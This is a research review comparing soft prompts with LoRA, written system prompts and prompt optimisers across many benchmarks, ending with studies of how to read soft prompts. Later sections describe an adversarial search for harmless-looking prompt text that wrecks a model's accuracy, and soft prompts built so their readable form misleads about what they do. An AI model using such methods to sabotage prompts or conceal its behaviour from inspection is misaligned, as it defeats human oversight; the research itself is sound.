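The soft prompt came last on every task. Scores typically varied between runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL, 0.1 on MNLI and 0.2 on SAMSum, so chance can't explain the gap between it and LoRA. The number of trained values doesn't explain the gap either, because the smaller LoRA had only about one and a half times as many as the soft prompt. A longer prompt would not have helped, because the WikiSQL score rose from 55.9% with 40 vectors to 63.1% with 264, then fell back to 55.9% with 520. LoRA's score stayed between 73.3% and 74.1% whether it had 4.7 million trained values or 604 million.

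Soft prompts reached parity on T5 but not on the larger GPT-3, so size alone does not guarantee parity. The kind of task also seems to matter. In most SuperGLUE tasks the model picks one of a few labels, but in WikiSQL, where the soft prompt fell furthest behind, it has to write a whole query in a formal language.

The choice of baseline also affects how well soft prompts appear to perform. On MNLI, the soft prompt scored within a point of full fine-tuning but three points below LoRA. A study that compared it only with full fine-tuning would have suggested near-parity. Lester and colleagues could not have included LoRA, which appeared two months after their paper.

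Longer training might narrow the GPT-3 gap, however. Hu and colleagues gave every method two passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 880 training steps on WikiSQL, 230 on SAMSum and 6,100 on MNLI. The T5 prompts had 30,000 steps, with smaller batches. The GPT-3 soft prompt came closest to LoRA on MNLI, where training was longest. If soft prompts learn slowly, some of the gap on WikiSQL may come from stopping early. The comparison is still fair for a developer with a fixed training budget.

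The same study also varied the amount of MNLI training data:

| Method | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 392,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 85.8% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Trained input embeddings | 37.6% | 75.2% | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| Trained layer prefixes | 48.3% | 82.5% | 85.9% | 89.6% |
| LoRA | 63.8% | 85.6% | 89.2% | 91.7% |

Guessing would give 33.3%, so with 100 examples the soft prompt had learned almost nothing. This surprised Hu and colleagues, and it contradicts the intuition that a method with few trained values should need little data. Training length also varied, with 200 steps for 100 examples, 2,000 steps for 1,000 examples, and only 400 steps for 10,000 examples. This makes the columns hard to compare, but within each column every method had the same number of steps.

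### Why soft prompts are hard to train

Other experiments confirm that soft prompts, especially long ones, can learn slowly. Lester and colleagues measured how long T5-XXL took to come within 1% of its final score on BoolQ, using 16 of Google's TPU chips. It took 21 minutes with a prompt of one vector, 53 minutes with 20 vectors, and almost four hours with 100.

Choosing a learning rate is another difficulty. *Residual Prompt Tuning* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tested five rates between 0.001 and 10 on T5-Large. Some SuperGLUE tasks did better with low rates, others with high ones, and one did well only at a particular value in between. A developer who trains prompts for many tasks may therefore have to repeat the search for each. Starting values mattered most when data were scarce, as Li and Liang had found for prefixes. On a task with 250 training examples, a ten-vector prompt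 for T5-Base scored 77.4 when it started from vocabulary embeddings and 72.9 from random numbers. On three larger tasks, the difference was at most 1.2 points.

*PrAd* (Ma, He and Fei, 2025) suggests a partial explanation for prefix tuning's performance. Training an adapter or a LoRA can start from the model's normal behaviour, but a new prefix has no starting value that leaves that behaviour unchanged. It draws attention away from the input from the first step, and training has to correct this while also fitting the prefix to the task.

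Razdaibiedina and colleagues changed the training procedure to make it more stable. They passed each vector $P_i$ through a small network $\phi$, which all the vectors share, and added the result to the original:

$$P_i' = P_i + \phi(P_i)$$

After training, they discarded the network and kept only the vectors $P_i'$. These vectors form an ordinary soft prompt of the usual size, so any improvement means that the usual training had failed to find a better prompt.

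With ten vectors, the change raised the SuperGLUE average from 62.5 to 65.2 on T5-Base and from 68.7 to 71.4 on T5-Large. It also made the learning rate much less important. The T5-Large average varied by less than two points across learning rates from 0.01 to 10. The term $P_i$ in the formula was essential. When the researchers generated the vectors with a feedforward network alone, as Li and Liang had done for prefixes, the T5-Large average fell to 61.2. With a recurrent network like the one in P-tuning, it fell to 43.2.

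The paper's headline figure is larger, a gain of seven points on T5-Base with 100 vectors. But the baseline score for ordinary prompt tuning comes from earlier papers that used a later release of T5, so the method may not account for the whole difference. Even after the improvement, ten-vector prompts remained 11 points behind full fine-tuning on both models. Better training closes part of the gap, but these experiments can't show whether the rest is due to training that is still imperfect or to limits on what a short prompt can express.

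### Evidence from decoder-only models

Most of this work used T5 or BERT instead of the decoder-only (left-to-right) models that dominate today. *PEFT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that train few parameters, criticises the field for this, for testing mainly on GLUE and SuperGLUE, and for often leaving out code and details that others need to reproduce the results.

Ma and colleagues tested prefix tuning on GPT-2 Small, a very small decoder-only model with 124 million parameters. They gave the lightweight methods similar numbers of stored parameters for each task.

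| Task | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Prefix tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | Accuracy, % | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| MNLI | Accuracy, % | 81.5 | 68.3 | 80.3 |
| E2E (restaurant descriptions) | BLEU | 68.2 | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| WebNLG | BLEU | 45.3 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| German-to-English translation | BLEU | 31.2 | 16.7 | 29.6 |
| XSum (news summaries) | ROUGE-1 | 35.1 | 30.8 | 33.7 |

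Prefix tuning did as well as LoRA or slightly better at judging sentiment and at turning short lists of facts into sentences. It did badly on MNLI and lost almost half the BLEU score in translation. GPT-2's training text was overwhelmingly English, so the translation result fits the prediction that prompts bring out existing skills more easily than they teach new ones. The MNLI result is harder to explain this way, unless a model this small also lacks the skill of comparing two sentences. Ma and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of "delta tuning" by Ding and colleagues as evidence that adapters generally perform better than prefix tuning and train more stably.

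Ma and colleagues' own method, PrAd, helps narrow down the cause. It applies LoRA or an adapter only while the model reads the input, and the frozen model then writes the answer. The trained parameters can therefore influence the answer only through cached keys and values, as with a soft prompt. On LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the LoRA version of PrAd matched ordinary LoRA on all four tasks, with 40.5 against 40.4 BLEU in translation, for example, so acting only through the cache didn't reduce performance there. The important difference may be that PrAd changes how the model processes the input's own tokens, whereas a soft prompt puts the same extra vectors in front of every input. Ma and colleagues didn't run prefix tuning on LLaMA-7B, so their results don't show how far a larger model would close the gap.

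### Results on current open models

Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) describes a comparison in which every method adapts the same model under the same conditions. In the language test, Llama-3.2-3B is trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Ordinary LoRA scored 48.1%, a variant that scales the correction $BA$ differently scored 53.2%, and a less common method called Lily scored 54.9%.

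The post gives no score for soft prompts, but its LoRA results matter for any comparison with them. A different scaling factor raised LoRA's score by five points, more than many of the differences researchers report between methods. Hugging Face also warns that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and cites a study in which LoRA caught up with supposedly better methods once it had a suitable learning rate. The warning also applies to new kinds of soft prompt. *ADePT* (Tang et al., 2025), for example, reports that its version of prompt tuning beat the leading lightweight methods across 23 language tasks.

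In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026) compared soft prompts and LoRA directly on current models. They had no stake in either, since they were proposing a third method, which trains the pixels of an image that accompanies each request. They used four models with 0.8 to 2 billion parameters that accept both text and images. The soft prompts had 64 to 81 vectors, one for each position the image would take up, and LoRA had rank 8.

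All three methods used reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote several answers, a program scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Each run made one pass through about 500 examples and used another 192 to choose the final version. The five tests were GSM8K and SVAMP (mathematics word problems), DROP (reasoning over a passage), bAbI (artificial logic puzzles) and ToolMind (structured calls to software tools). An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

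Soft prompts scored higher than LoRA in at least 15 of the 20 combinations of model and test. The table gives the accuracy of both methods on four of the tests, with the soft prompt first.

| Model | DROP | GSM8K | SVAMP | ToolMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL-1.6B | 52.9 / 28.8 | 64.7 / 60.5 | 77.3 / 74.0 | 94.2 / 15.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 37.6 / 33.7 | 49.7 / 49.5 | 35.0 / 46.7 | 77.5 / 60.1 |
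| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 54.6 / 51.1 | 56.8 / 56.2 | 71.7 / 70.1 | 98.3 / 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 67.1 / 67.2 | 78.5 / 74.6 | 82.0 / 85.0 | 90.8 / 87.4 |

Many of these leads are within the margin of error, but in at least seven cases the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, including ToolMind on all four models. On bAbI, soft prompts led by 31 points on Qwen2-VL-2B but trailed by 16 on Qwen3.5-2B. Training was reasonably stable. Over three runs on Qwen3.5-0.8B, scores for soft prompts and LoRA had standard deviations between 0.6 and 2.7 points, depending on the test.

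These are the best results for soft prompts against LoRA in these comparisons, and they are evidence that soft prompts aren't always the weaker method. But the untrained models often failed for reasons that a prompt can easily fix. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 7.7% on SVAMP without training and 30.0% when the researchers put random text before the question. Random text can't teach arithmetic, so the low score was partly due to something other than weak arithmetic, and Chudoba and colleagues note that exact matching penalises answers in the wrong format. A soft prompt that gets the model to answer in the right format can raise the score a lot without adding any skill.

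The results for Qwen3.5-2B support this reading. It was the strongest of the four models before training, with 55.2% on bAbI and 86.7% on SVAMP. The soft prompt lowered these scores to 48.1% and 82.0%, while LoRA raised the bAbI score to 64.2% and left the SVAMP score roughly unchanged. LoRA may also have been at a disadvantage on the other models, since 15.7% on ToolMind looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method, and three of the four models had only one LoRA run per test. Chudoba and colleagues also trained soft prompts and images on three larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, but did not train LoRA on them. The study therefore doesn't show whether the lead over LoRA would hold on models closer in size to those that companies deploy.

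Soft prompts also do well in two other settings. *Prompt Tuning Can Simply Adapt Large Language Models to Text Encoders* (Zhao et al., 2025) used them to make language models produce sentence embeddings, which software can compare for similarity of meaning. Training a few vectors, less than 0.001% of the parameters, was competitive with LoRA. Soft prompts can also improve LoRA's results when the two are combined. When Hu and colleagues trained 12 input vectors together with a LoRA for GPT-3, accuracy on WikiSQL rose from 73.8% to 75.0%, and with a higher LoRA rank it reached 76.2%, the best result in their study. The combination did not improve accuracy on MNLI.

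### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all of these tests give the model one self-contained input and score one answer. The GPT-3 experiments used sequences of 384 tokens for WikiSQL and 2,048 for SAMSum, where the model summarises conversations rather than taking part in them. A system prompt has to keep working throughout a conversation, as the text after it grows and the user changes the subject. The theory suggests that the influence of a short text prompt can fade over a long answer, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of a soft prompt, so this would be worth testing directly.

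The tests also use a separate soft prompt for each task. Lester and colleagues, for example, never mixed SuperGLUE tasks in a single soft prompt. A system prompt, however, commonly sets a role, a tone, a list of forbidden topics and a format together. To train a soft prompt to do the same, a developer would need examples that cover the rules in combination, including cases where they conflict. High accuracy on BoolQ or GSM8K does not show whether twenty or a hundred vectors can hold that many instructions, or whether a developer could add a rule later without retraining the whole prompt.

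ToolMind adds tool use to the comparison, but exact matching against a fixed answer is a narrow test of it. In practice, an agent has to read tool results, detect failed calls and try something else, often over many steps. Soft prompts' clear lead on ToolMind may reflect how well they get the model to follow a strict output format, which is only one part of using tools.

Side effects receive little attention too. Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison* measures one by testing how well the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text after training on mathematics. A developer would also want to know whether a soft prompt trained for one task makes the model worse at following other requests while the prompt is in place.

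## Task performance compared with written prompts

A comparison with LoRA helps a developer who would otherwise train the model, but for many tasks the alternative is to write a system prompt. The early evidence on that choice is out of date, because when Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts with text prompts in 2021, neither GPT-3 nor their version of T5 had been trained to follow instructions. A text prompt for such a model has to be the start of a document that the model can continue, usually a few solved examples followed by a new question. A soft prompt could be trained on thousands of labelled examples that showed the task, the allowed answers and their format.

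### Instruction tuning

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, changed the model instead of the prompt. They took a Google model with 137 billion parameters and trained it further on 62 datasets rewritten as instructions, with ten phrasings for each dataset. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, they sorted the datasets into 12 types and tested each type on a model instruction-tuned only on the others. With its best phrasing and no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets and GPT-3 with examples on 10.

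The model did much worse on new tasks when it was trained on the same data without the instructions, or with only the dataset's name. Instruction tuning helped little when the task was to finish a sentence, because an instruction added almost nothing there. Instruction tuning lowered performance on new tasks in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but much smaller models now follow written prompts.

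With instruction tuning, a model learns once, during training, part of what each task's prompt would otherwise have to teach it. A developer who wants a sentiment classifier no longer needs labelled reviews to convey that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", because one sentence is enough. A soft prompt can still add whatever that sentence leaves out. Instruction tuning made written prompts a much stronger alternative to soft prompts, though Wei and colleagues found that soft prompts also worked better on FLAN than on the original model.

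Some researchers have combined soft prompts with written ones. In *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model* (2022), Ye, Jang and colleagues used T0, an instruction-tuned relative of T5. For each new question, they retrieved a soft prompt trained on similar examples and added it to the written prompt, which improved results on 10 of 11 datasets. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes a soft prompt for medical questions that is placed before a written prompt containing instructions and solved examples.

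### Measured gaps on instruction-tuned models

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*. They tested four instruction-tuned models with no system prompt, with a full written one, and with soft prompts of 1, 4 and 16 vectors trained on reference answers. The tests were GSM8K, with a written prompt of about 1,584 tokens that included solved problems, and RoleLLM, in which the model plays one of 95 characters. Each character's prompt, about 337 tokens long, describes a personality and a way of speaking, and forbids the model to reveal that it is an AI. GPT-4o compared each reply with a reference reply from GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of replies that won.

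| Model | Test | No prompt | Written prompt | Best soft prompt | Distilled vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | RoleLLM | 17.7 | 47.6 | 31.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 42.0 | 43.6 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RoleLLM | 41.8 | 65.4 | 36.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 70.2 | 74.3 | 65.4 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RoleLLM | 60.4 | 69.3 | 46.7 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 73.7 | 82.0 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
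| Qwen3-4B | RoleLLM | 38.8 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 70.0 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 83.2 |

The written prompt did better than the best of the three soft prompts in all eight comparisons. In four of the eight, the best soft prompt did worse than no prompt. Longer soft prompts mostly helped on GSM8K, but on RoleLLM every increase in length lowered the score on every model.

The last column shows that a single vector can hold enough information for these tasks, and that it kept 98.9% of the written prompt's performance on average. These results come from a different kind of training, called distillation. The model first answers a set of queries with the written prompt in place. Training then adjusts the vector until the model, given the vector instead of the prompt, assigns nearly the same probabilities to each token of those answers. A smaller part of the loss trains the vector so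 that the model can reconstruct the prompt's text from it.

The ordinary soft prompts therefore seem to have failed because of their training material. Dong and colleagues found that the model's own answers were generally better for training than the reference answers, except on the smallest model. This may also explain why soft prompts did well in Chudoba and colleagues' experiments, which used reinforcement learning to train them on the model's own answers. But Dong and colleagues were promoting distillation and had less reason to tune the ordinary soft prompts carefully. Written prompts also have an advantage on RoleLLM, because the character description largely defines the task.

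Another comparison on Llama-3.1-8B gave the opposite result. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained 20-vector soft prompts on hundreds of varied language tasks, with 450 examples each. The soft prompts averaged about 0.72 on ROUGE-L, compared with about 0.24 for the tasks' written descriptions. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer.

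Much of this gap could come from the format of the answers. If the reference is the single word "plausible" and the model gives that word inside a ten-word sentence, all of the reference appears in the answer, but only a tenth of the answer appears in the reference. The F1 score, which combines these two fractions, is then $2 \times 0.1 \times 1 / 1.1 \approx 0.18$. Training quickly produces a soft prompt that makes the model give only the label. The written prompts contained no solved examples to show the format. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, adding eight such examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.6% to 80.1%.

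The size of the gap depends on how much effort goes into each prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, found similarly mixed results. The instructions improved performance in many targeted settings, had no measurable effect in some studies and did worse than fine-tuning in others.

### Automatic optimisation of text prompts

A developer who has labelled examples can also use them to improve a text prompt. Early methods used gradients, as soft prompt training does. The method in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) keeps continuous vectors but replaces them with the nearest token embeddings before each forward pass. It computes the gradient at those embeddings and uses it to update the continuous vectors. The result is a prompt that anyone can type, though it may not form a sensible sentence. Training an ordinary soft prompt and rounding it to the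 nearest tokens only at the end works much worse. *RLPrompt* (2022) describes an earlier gradient method, AutoPrompt, as unstable, and instead uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that writes the prompts.

Newer optimisers rely on a language model's ability to read and write. In Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, the optimiser treats a failed attempt as text that another model can criticise. It works as follows:

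1. The developer supplies a system with simple starting prompts, a set of tasks, and a function that scores each answer and explains the score in words, for instance with a compiler's error message. GEPA reserves some tasks for validation and scores the starting prompts on them.
2. GEPA picks one of the versions it has found so far.
3. It runs that version on a small batch of other tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool calls, answers and scores, together with the explanations.
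4. A language model reads these records, works out which parts of the prompt led to the failures, and rewrites it. If the system has several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score rises, GEPA tests the version on all the validation tasks and keeps it. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget of task runs, then returns the version with the best validation average.

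In step 2, GEPA picks at random among the versions that lead on at least one validation task, with probability proportional to the number of tasks each leads on. Suppose version A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on three tasks, B scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and C scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. GEPA picks A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third, and drops C, which leads on none. Always continuing from A, which has the best average, would lose whatever made B better on the third task. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best version.

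The HotpotQA task requires combining facts from several documents. The starting prompt for its second search only named the input and output fields. GEPA rewrote it to explain that this search should find what the first one missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that they used to train a LoRA for the same model. GRPO training used 24,000 task runs for each benchmark.

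| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's budget of task runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
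| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and raised the average score by 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for GRPO. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. Over the full optimization, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO. GRPO might have improved with more training, since its 24,000 runs added only one point on HotpotQA and other projects often use hundreds of thousands. GRPO's win on AIME fits the idea that a prompt brings out skills more easily than it adds them, though the test has only 30 problems.

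The experiments did not include soft prompts, so they can't show that GEPA would beat a soft prompt trained on the same tasks. They do weaken an important argument for soft prompts, which is that only continuous vectors can make good use of training data. GEPA also needs no access to the model's weights. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights are not public, from 53.0 to 65.2.

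Later tests found less consistent gains. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 250 mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points, while a hand-engineered prompt raised it by 2.0, which was not statistically significant. Some of GEPA's gain came from formatting rules, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a test of scientific programming, found no broadly useful improvement from GEPA, and meaningful gains only when the prompt included substantial knowledge of the field. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompt did best on the model it was written for, but a hand-written prompt beat it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both tests. The scores imply that each test had only about 36 questions, so one answer changes a score by almost three points.

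### Effects inside the model

In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined how instructions, solved examples and soft prompts change a model's internal vectors. Each sentence they used had one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents. At every layer, they measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the vectors of sentences in different categories. They did this for the sentence's own tokens and for the last token of the input, from which the model predicts its answer.

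Solved examples made the categories easier to separate in the early and middle layers. An instruction hardly changed the sentence's vectors and acted mainly on the last token. Soft prompts had almost no effect in the early layers and acted later than either the examples or the instruction. They gave higher accuracy than solved examples, even though the examples separated the categories better at the last token.

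The researchers explain this by dividing a correct answer into two steps. The model's vectors must separate the categories, and then its output layer must turn that separation into the right word. They conclude that soft prompts mainly improve the second step. Other evidence also suggests that soft prompts are good at getting a model to answer in the required form.

A soft prompt trained for one kind of label also made the other two kinds much harder to separate in the later layers, more than solved examples did. For instance, a soft prompt trained to detect sentiment may leave less information about the topic for later use. That could be a problem for an assistant that handles many kinds of request, but the study tested only classification. It also used base models without instruction tuning, so written instructions may act differently in the models that companies deploy.

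### Changing a refund rule

A developer can write a system prompt by stating the desired behaviour in a sentence, but training a soft prompt requires examples of that behaviour and a loss function. This difference matters most when the behaviour has to change, such as when a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days after delivery to 14 and its support assistant has to apply the new limit.

To shorten a refund window from 30 days to 14 in a system prompt, a developer changes the number and looks for other passages that depend on it, such as a sample reply about a refund on day 20. The developer then tests the change by asking about purchases that arrived 10, 14, 15, 30 and 31 days ago. Only the answers for days 15 and 30 should switch from yes to no. Restoring the old text undoes the change.

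A soft prompt spreads a refund rule across thousands of trained values, so the developer can't change the refund period from 30 days to 14 by editing a number. Suppose the soft prompt was trained on 1,000 conversations, including 60 about refunds, and 25 of those 60 concern purchases between 15 and 30 days old. The developer has to rewrite those 25 answers, correct any others that mention the period, and probably add cases around day 14, because the old data had no cutoff there. Retraining then changes all the vectors, so the developer has to retest delivery times, tone and everything else the prompt controls. Editing a system prompt can have side effects too, but the developer can at least see that every other instruction is the same.

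Undoing the change is just as easy at first, since the developer can load the old soft prompt file. It becomes harder if the shop has since introduced a new delivery fee. In a system prompt, the developer can restore the old refund sentence and keep the fee. The old soft prompt lacks the fee and the new one has the wrong refund period, so the developer must train a third.

Distillation removes much of this work. The developer edits the written prompt and trains a new vector to copy its effect. According to Dong and colleagues, this training takes 100 to 180 queries and no labelled answers. People still maintain the written prompt, and the vector is a compressed copy of it. The developer can also train a soft prompt for tone and state the refund period in ordinary text beside it.

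The example is a strong argument for system prompts over soft prompts, but it applies equally to LoRA and full fine-tuning, which also store the rule in trained numbers. It therefore doesn't explain why developers who do train something usually choose LoRA.

### Hard-to-describe tasks and sensitive wording

A refund period is easy to state, but some tasks are much easier to demonstrate. Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, used soft prompts to tell AI-written text from human writing, a difference that people can illustrate with thousands of examples but struggle to put into words. They trained one soft prompt, $c_{\text{ai}}$, to make AI-written text more probable than human text, and another, $c_{\text{h}}$, to do the reverse. For a new text $x$, a frozen model $q$ computes

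$$\log q(x \mid c_{\text{ai}}) - \log q(x \mid c_{\text{h}}),$$

and the detector labels the text as AI-written if the result exceeds a threshold.

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, the detector caught 92.9% of AI texts in one benchmark and 84.0% in another, having trained on neither. The best competing methods caught 68.7% and 64.6%. The detector's rate fell to 40.6% when the AI text had been paraphrased. The main comparison shows that soft prompts suit the task, but it did not include a pair of written descriptions, so it doesn't measure how much worse those would do. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) reports that written prompts did substantially worse than trained soft prompts at producing embeddings of whole texts.

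Written prompts can also fail because of details that should not matter. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it look for harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025. A prompt with irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut accuracy from 76% to 10%, although it still described the task correctly. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. This was a deliberate search for the worst case, but a developer writing a prompt by hand can't know in advance which wording will make it fail.

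Models also fail to follow some instructions that they understand. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) attributes this to training that gives them a strong tendency to act as a helpful, knowledgeable assistant. Its method compares the model's predictions under the developer's system prompt with those under a default one and amplifies the difference. This raised refusal rates by up to 45 percentage points in a test where the model should refuse off-topic requests, so the system prompt alone had fallen well short of its intended effect.

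Soft prompts avoid the problem of choosing words, but they are sensitive to learning rates and starting values, as earlier experiments found. Users also still phrase their own requests in many ways. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) addresses that variation by training soft prompts on paraphrased instructions, with an extra loss term that pushes the model to respond similarly to different phrasings. Performance improved on both models tested, Flan-XL and Alpaca, especially with instructions the models had not seen in training.

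## Attempts to read soft prompts

Developers can read a system prompt to check its instructions, but a soft prompt is a matrix of numbers, so they must first translate its vectors into words. This looks feasible because the vectors have the same length as token embeddings and enter the model at the same place. Researchers have looked up the words with the nearest embeddings, asked the model itself to describe the soft prompt, and trained a second model to translate the vectors.

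### The nearest words in the vocabulary

The simplest method replaces each trained vector $P_i$ with the token whose embedding is most similar to it:

$$\hat{w}_i = \arg\max_{w}\; \text{sim}(P_i, E_w)$$

Here $E_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, and the similarity is usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them.

Lester and colleagues listed the five nearest tokens for each vector in their T5 prompts. These tokens usually had closely related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the embedding space didn't produce such clusters, so the trained vectors seem to represent something like word meanings. In prompts trained on BoolQ, the nearest tokens often included "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science.

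When training started from the embeddings of the class labels, those labels were often still among the tokens nearest the trained vectors. This is weak evidence that training stores the permitted answers in the prompt, since training may not have moved the vectors far. The labels also turned up near prompts that had started from random numbers or sampled vocabulary, usually close to several vectors at once, which is better evidence.

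However, the tokens did not form an instruction when read in order. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same nearest tokens. Lester and colleagues suggest that such prompts have spare capacity, or that the model has trouble tying information to a particular position.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, print complete readings of 100-vector BoolQ prompts for the smallest T5. The readings are a jumble of Romanian words and word fragments in which "yes" appears repeatedly. The best of these prompts reached 62% accuracy, compared with 38% for the model without a prompt. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the prompt had only switched the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". In that case, "yes" would be the one informative word in the reading. Patel and colleagues also note that replacing a soft prompt's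 vectors with the nearest tokens eliminates its entire gain.

### Working prompts that read as unrelated text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how much the nearest words reveal about what a prompt does. They picked a text first, then trained a soft prompt to perform an unrelated task while staying close to the embeddings of that text. To do this they added a second term to the loss:

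$$L'(P) = L(P) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lVert P_i - E_{w_i}\rVert^2$$

$L(P)$ is the ordinary task loss, $w_1, \dots, w_p$ are the tokens of the chosen text, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to distance from that text. The main experiments used $\gamma = 0.01$, and training started from the embeddings of the chosen text.

Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They chose 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. For each text and task, they also trained a prompt of the same length with $\gamma = 0$. The table gives averages over all the texts and three runs. The last column shows how closely the nearest tokens matched the chosen text.

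| Task | Accuracy without the distance term | Accuracy with the distance term | Match with the chosen text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two ratings) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five ratings) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| AGNews (topic of a news article) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| TREC (type of answer a question needs) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

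One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, whose nearest tokens formed a line of C++ code, rated film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt. The text could also contradict the task. For example, a prompt that made the model classify a sentence's sentiment could read as an instruction to flip that sentiment.

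Khashabi and colleagues then wrote five correct descriptions of each task and trained prompts to stay close to those. These prompts were on average 1.6% less accurate than unconstrained prompts, while the drop for irrelevant texts was about 1.5%. A prompt that reads as a correct description of its task therefore works no better than one that reads as irrelevant text. The drop was smaller in larger models. On SST-2, it was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Very short texts were harder to imitate, and the match fell below 60 for texts of four tokens.

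The reading fails because it discards almost all the information in the prompt. Each vector in GPT-2 Large contains 1,280 numbers, so a 14-vector prompt contains 17,920 numbers, or about 573,000 bits at four bytes per number. The reading is a choice of 14 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which is only about 219 bits. All the vectors in a region around each token are read as that token, but a deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region.

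These prompts were built to mislead, so they don't show that the nearest words of an ordinary soft prompt are usually wrong. The science words near the BoolQ prompts may well reflect the training data. But no one can tell from the nearest words alone whether they are informative or misleading.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, repeated the test with a strict limit on distance. They trained new word vectors for an image generator, an object detector and an image classifier, all of which use a text encoder. Each vector had to represent one of 40 visual concepts while staying near the embedding of an "anchor" word. The vector could move at most $\delta d$ from the anchor, where $d$ is the distance from the anchor to the closest other word. When $\delta = 0.5$, no other word can be closer to the vector than the anchor is. With 40 concepts, ten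 anchors, four values of $\delta$ and three models, they trained 4,800 vectors.

Performance stopped improving at $\delta = 0.5$, so vectors that still read as the anchor word worked as well as vectors with more freedom. Anchors unrelated to the concept worked as well as the concept's own name. A vector next to "cat" made the generator draw a vase. For a sombrero vector anchored to "strawberry", the generator drew strawberries when the researchers used only the text encoder's early layers, and drew a sombrero only when they kept the late layers too. They compare such vectors to adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that greatly change a model's behaviour. The word nearest a vector can therefore correctly describe how the early layers process it but not what the generator draws.

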